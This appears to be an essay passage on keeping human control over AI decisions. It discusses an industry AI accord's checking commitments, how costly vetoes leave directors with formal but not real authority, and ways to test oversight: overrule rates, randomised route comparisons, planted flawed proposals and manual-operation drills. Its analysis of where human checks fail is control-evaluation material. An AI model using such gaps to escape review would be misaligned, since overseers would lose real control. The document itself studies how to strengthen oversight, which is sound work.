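After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). All four promises concern checking, so meeting every deadline would not limit how fast a company may go or reserve any decision for people.

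The accord may still have some force. The Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, can act against businesses that deceive consumers. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord would risk legal action. Employees and journalists can also check what a company does against the specific promises it made in public.

### When the right to refuse is empty

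The main objection to handing over only part of the thinking is that people can keep every formal right to decide and still control nothing. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who in 1997 distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Someone who prepares the options for a busy superior often has the real authority, because the superior tends to approve what she is given.

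Refusing can be too costly even when nobody forbids it. Suppose a director suspects that the AI's plan is bad but can't prove it. If she blocks a good plan, everyone will see that she overruled a machine that was right, and she may lose her job. If she approves a bad one, people will mostly blame the AI. Say the first mistake would hurt her ten times as much as the second. If *p* is the chance that the plan is bad, she is better off refusing only when:

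*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10

She will therefore veto the plan only if she is more than 91% sure it is bad, and will approve it even if she is 80% sure. The company could correct this by judging her on her record over many decisions instead of punishing her for one unlucky veto. Punishing her for every bad plan she approves would be a poor solution, because it would push her back into the moral crumple zone.

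Refusing a strategy also costs more when there is no alternative. If the AI presents a single strategy worth $10 million a year and the board turns it down, the company may be left with nothing for months. If the AI must also present a quite different strategy worth $9.5 million a year, turning down the first costs only $500,000 a year. A second strategy helps directors who distrust the first one, but not those who distrust the AI, because it wrote both.

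The second half of the objection, that people may be unable to follow the AI's reasons, is harder to answer. The director can ask for a simpler explanation, but one simple enough for her to follow may leave out whatever makes the plan good or bad. As AI improves, this will happen more often. The objection doesn't rule out people handing over part of the thinking and keeping the rest, but having a person at the top of an organisation chart isn't enough evidence that they have done so.

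### A test for real control

A better way to tell whether people can hand over part of their thinking and keep the rest is to measure how often they overrule the AI and whether outcomes improve when they do. Neither measure is enough alone. People who constantly overrule a good AI may only be interfering, and a low rate of overruling isn't necessarily a problem, since people would lose nothing by never overruling a perfect AI.

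When the manager overrules the AI, nobody sees what the AI's route would have earned. If they disagree and both routes are safe, the company could choose between them at random. Suppose she objects 200 times in a year, and the company follows her 100 times and the AI 100 times. If the voyages earn an average of $52,000 when it follows her and $50,000 when it follows the AI, her objections seem to be worth an average of $2,000 each.

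But luck could easily produce that gap. If the profits of individual voyages typically vary by about $20,000, the standard error of the difference is:

20,000 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ $2,800

The company would need about 1,600 objections to routes, or eight years of them, to bring this down to $1,000 and be reasonably confident that a $2,000 improvement was real. It chooses routes all the time but may order only one ship a year, so it could never learn from the results alone whether the board improves decisions about ordering ships.

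For rare decisions, planted proposals are more useful, because the examiner knows which ones are bad. Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring the share of flawed proposals that people reject, but the share of sound proposals they reject needs to be measured too. Suppose two boards each see 50 flawed proposals and 50 sound ones over several years of exercises, and both reject 40 of the flawed ones. The first board also rejects five of the sound ones, while the second rejects 40. Their scores on the flawed proposals are the same, but the second board is no better than chance at telling good plans from bad.

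Examiners can put only the flaws they think of into planted proposals, and a superintelligent AI may make different mistakes. The exercises also have to resemble real decisions, including the consequences of saying no. A director who readily rejects a proposal in a drill may approve a similar one when the fleet's insurance depends on accepting the AI's advice.

If the company ran these tests honestly, it might find that people's objections no longer improved anything. It would then have little reason to keep asking the manager about ordinary routes, but it would still have a reason to preserve its ability to take the planning back. It could test that ability directly by having people run part of the fleet for a week without AI. If they couldn't, the company would learn that it had already handed over route planning, and it might still have time to train someone.

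The second half of the test doesn't work for aims. When the directors insist on serving the island, the company earns $1 million a year less than it would under the AI's plan. They knew what the port would cost and chose to keep it, so the lower profit doesn't show that they made a mistake or that their control did harm. The test for such a decision is whether ships still call at the island a year later, after the AI has rewritten the timetable a few hundred times.
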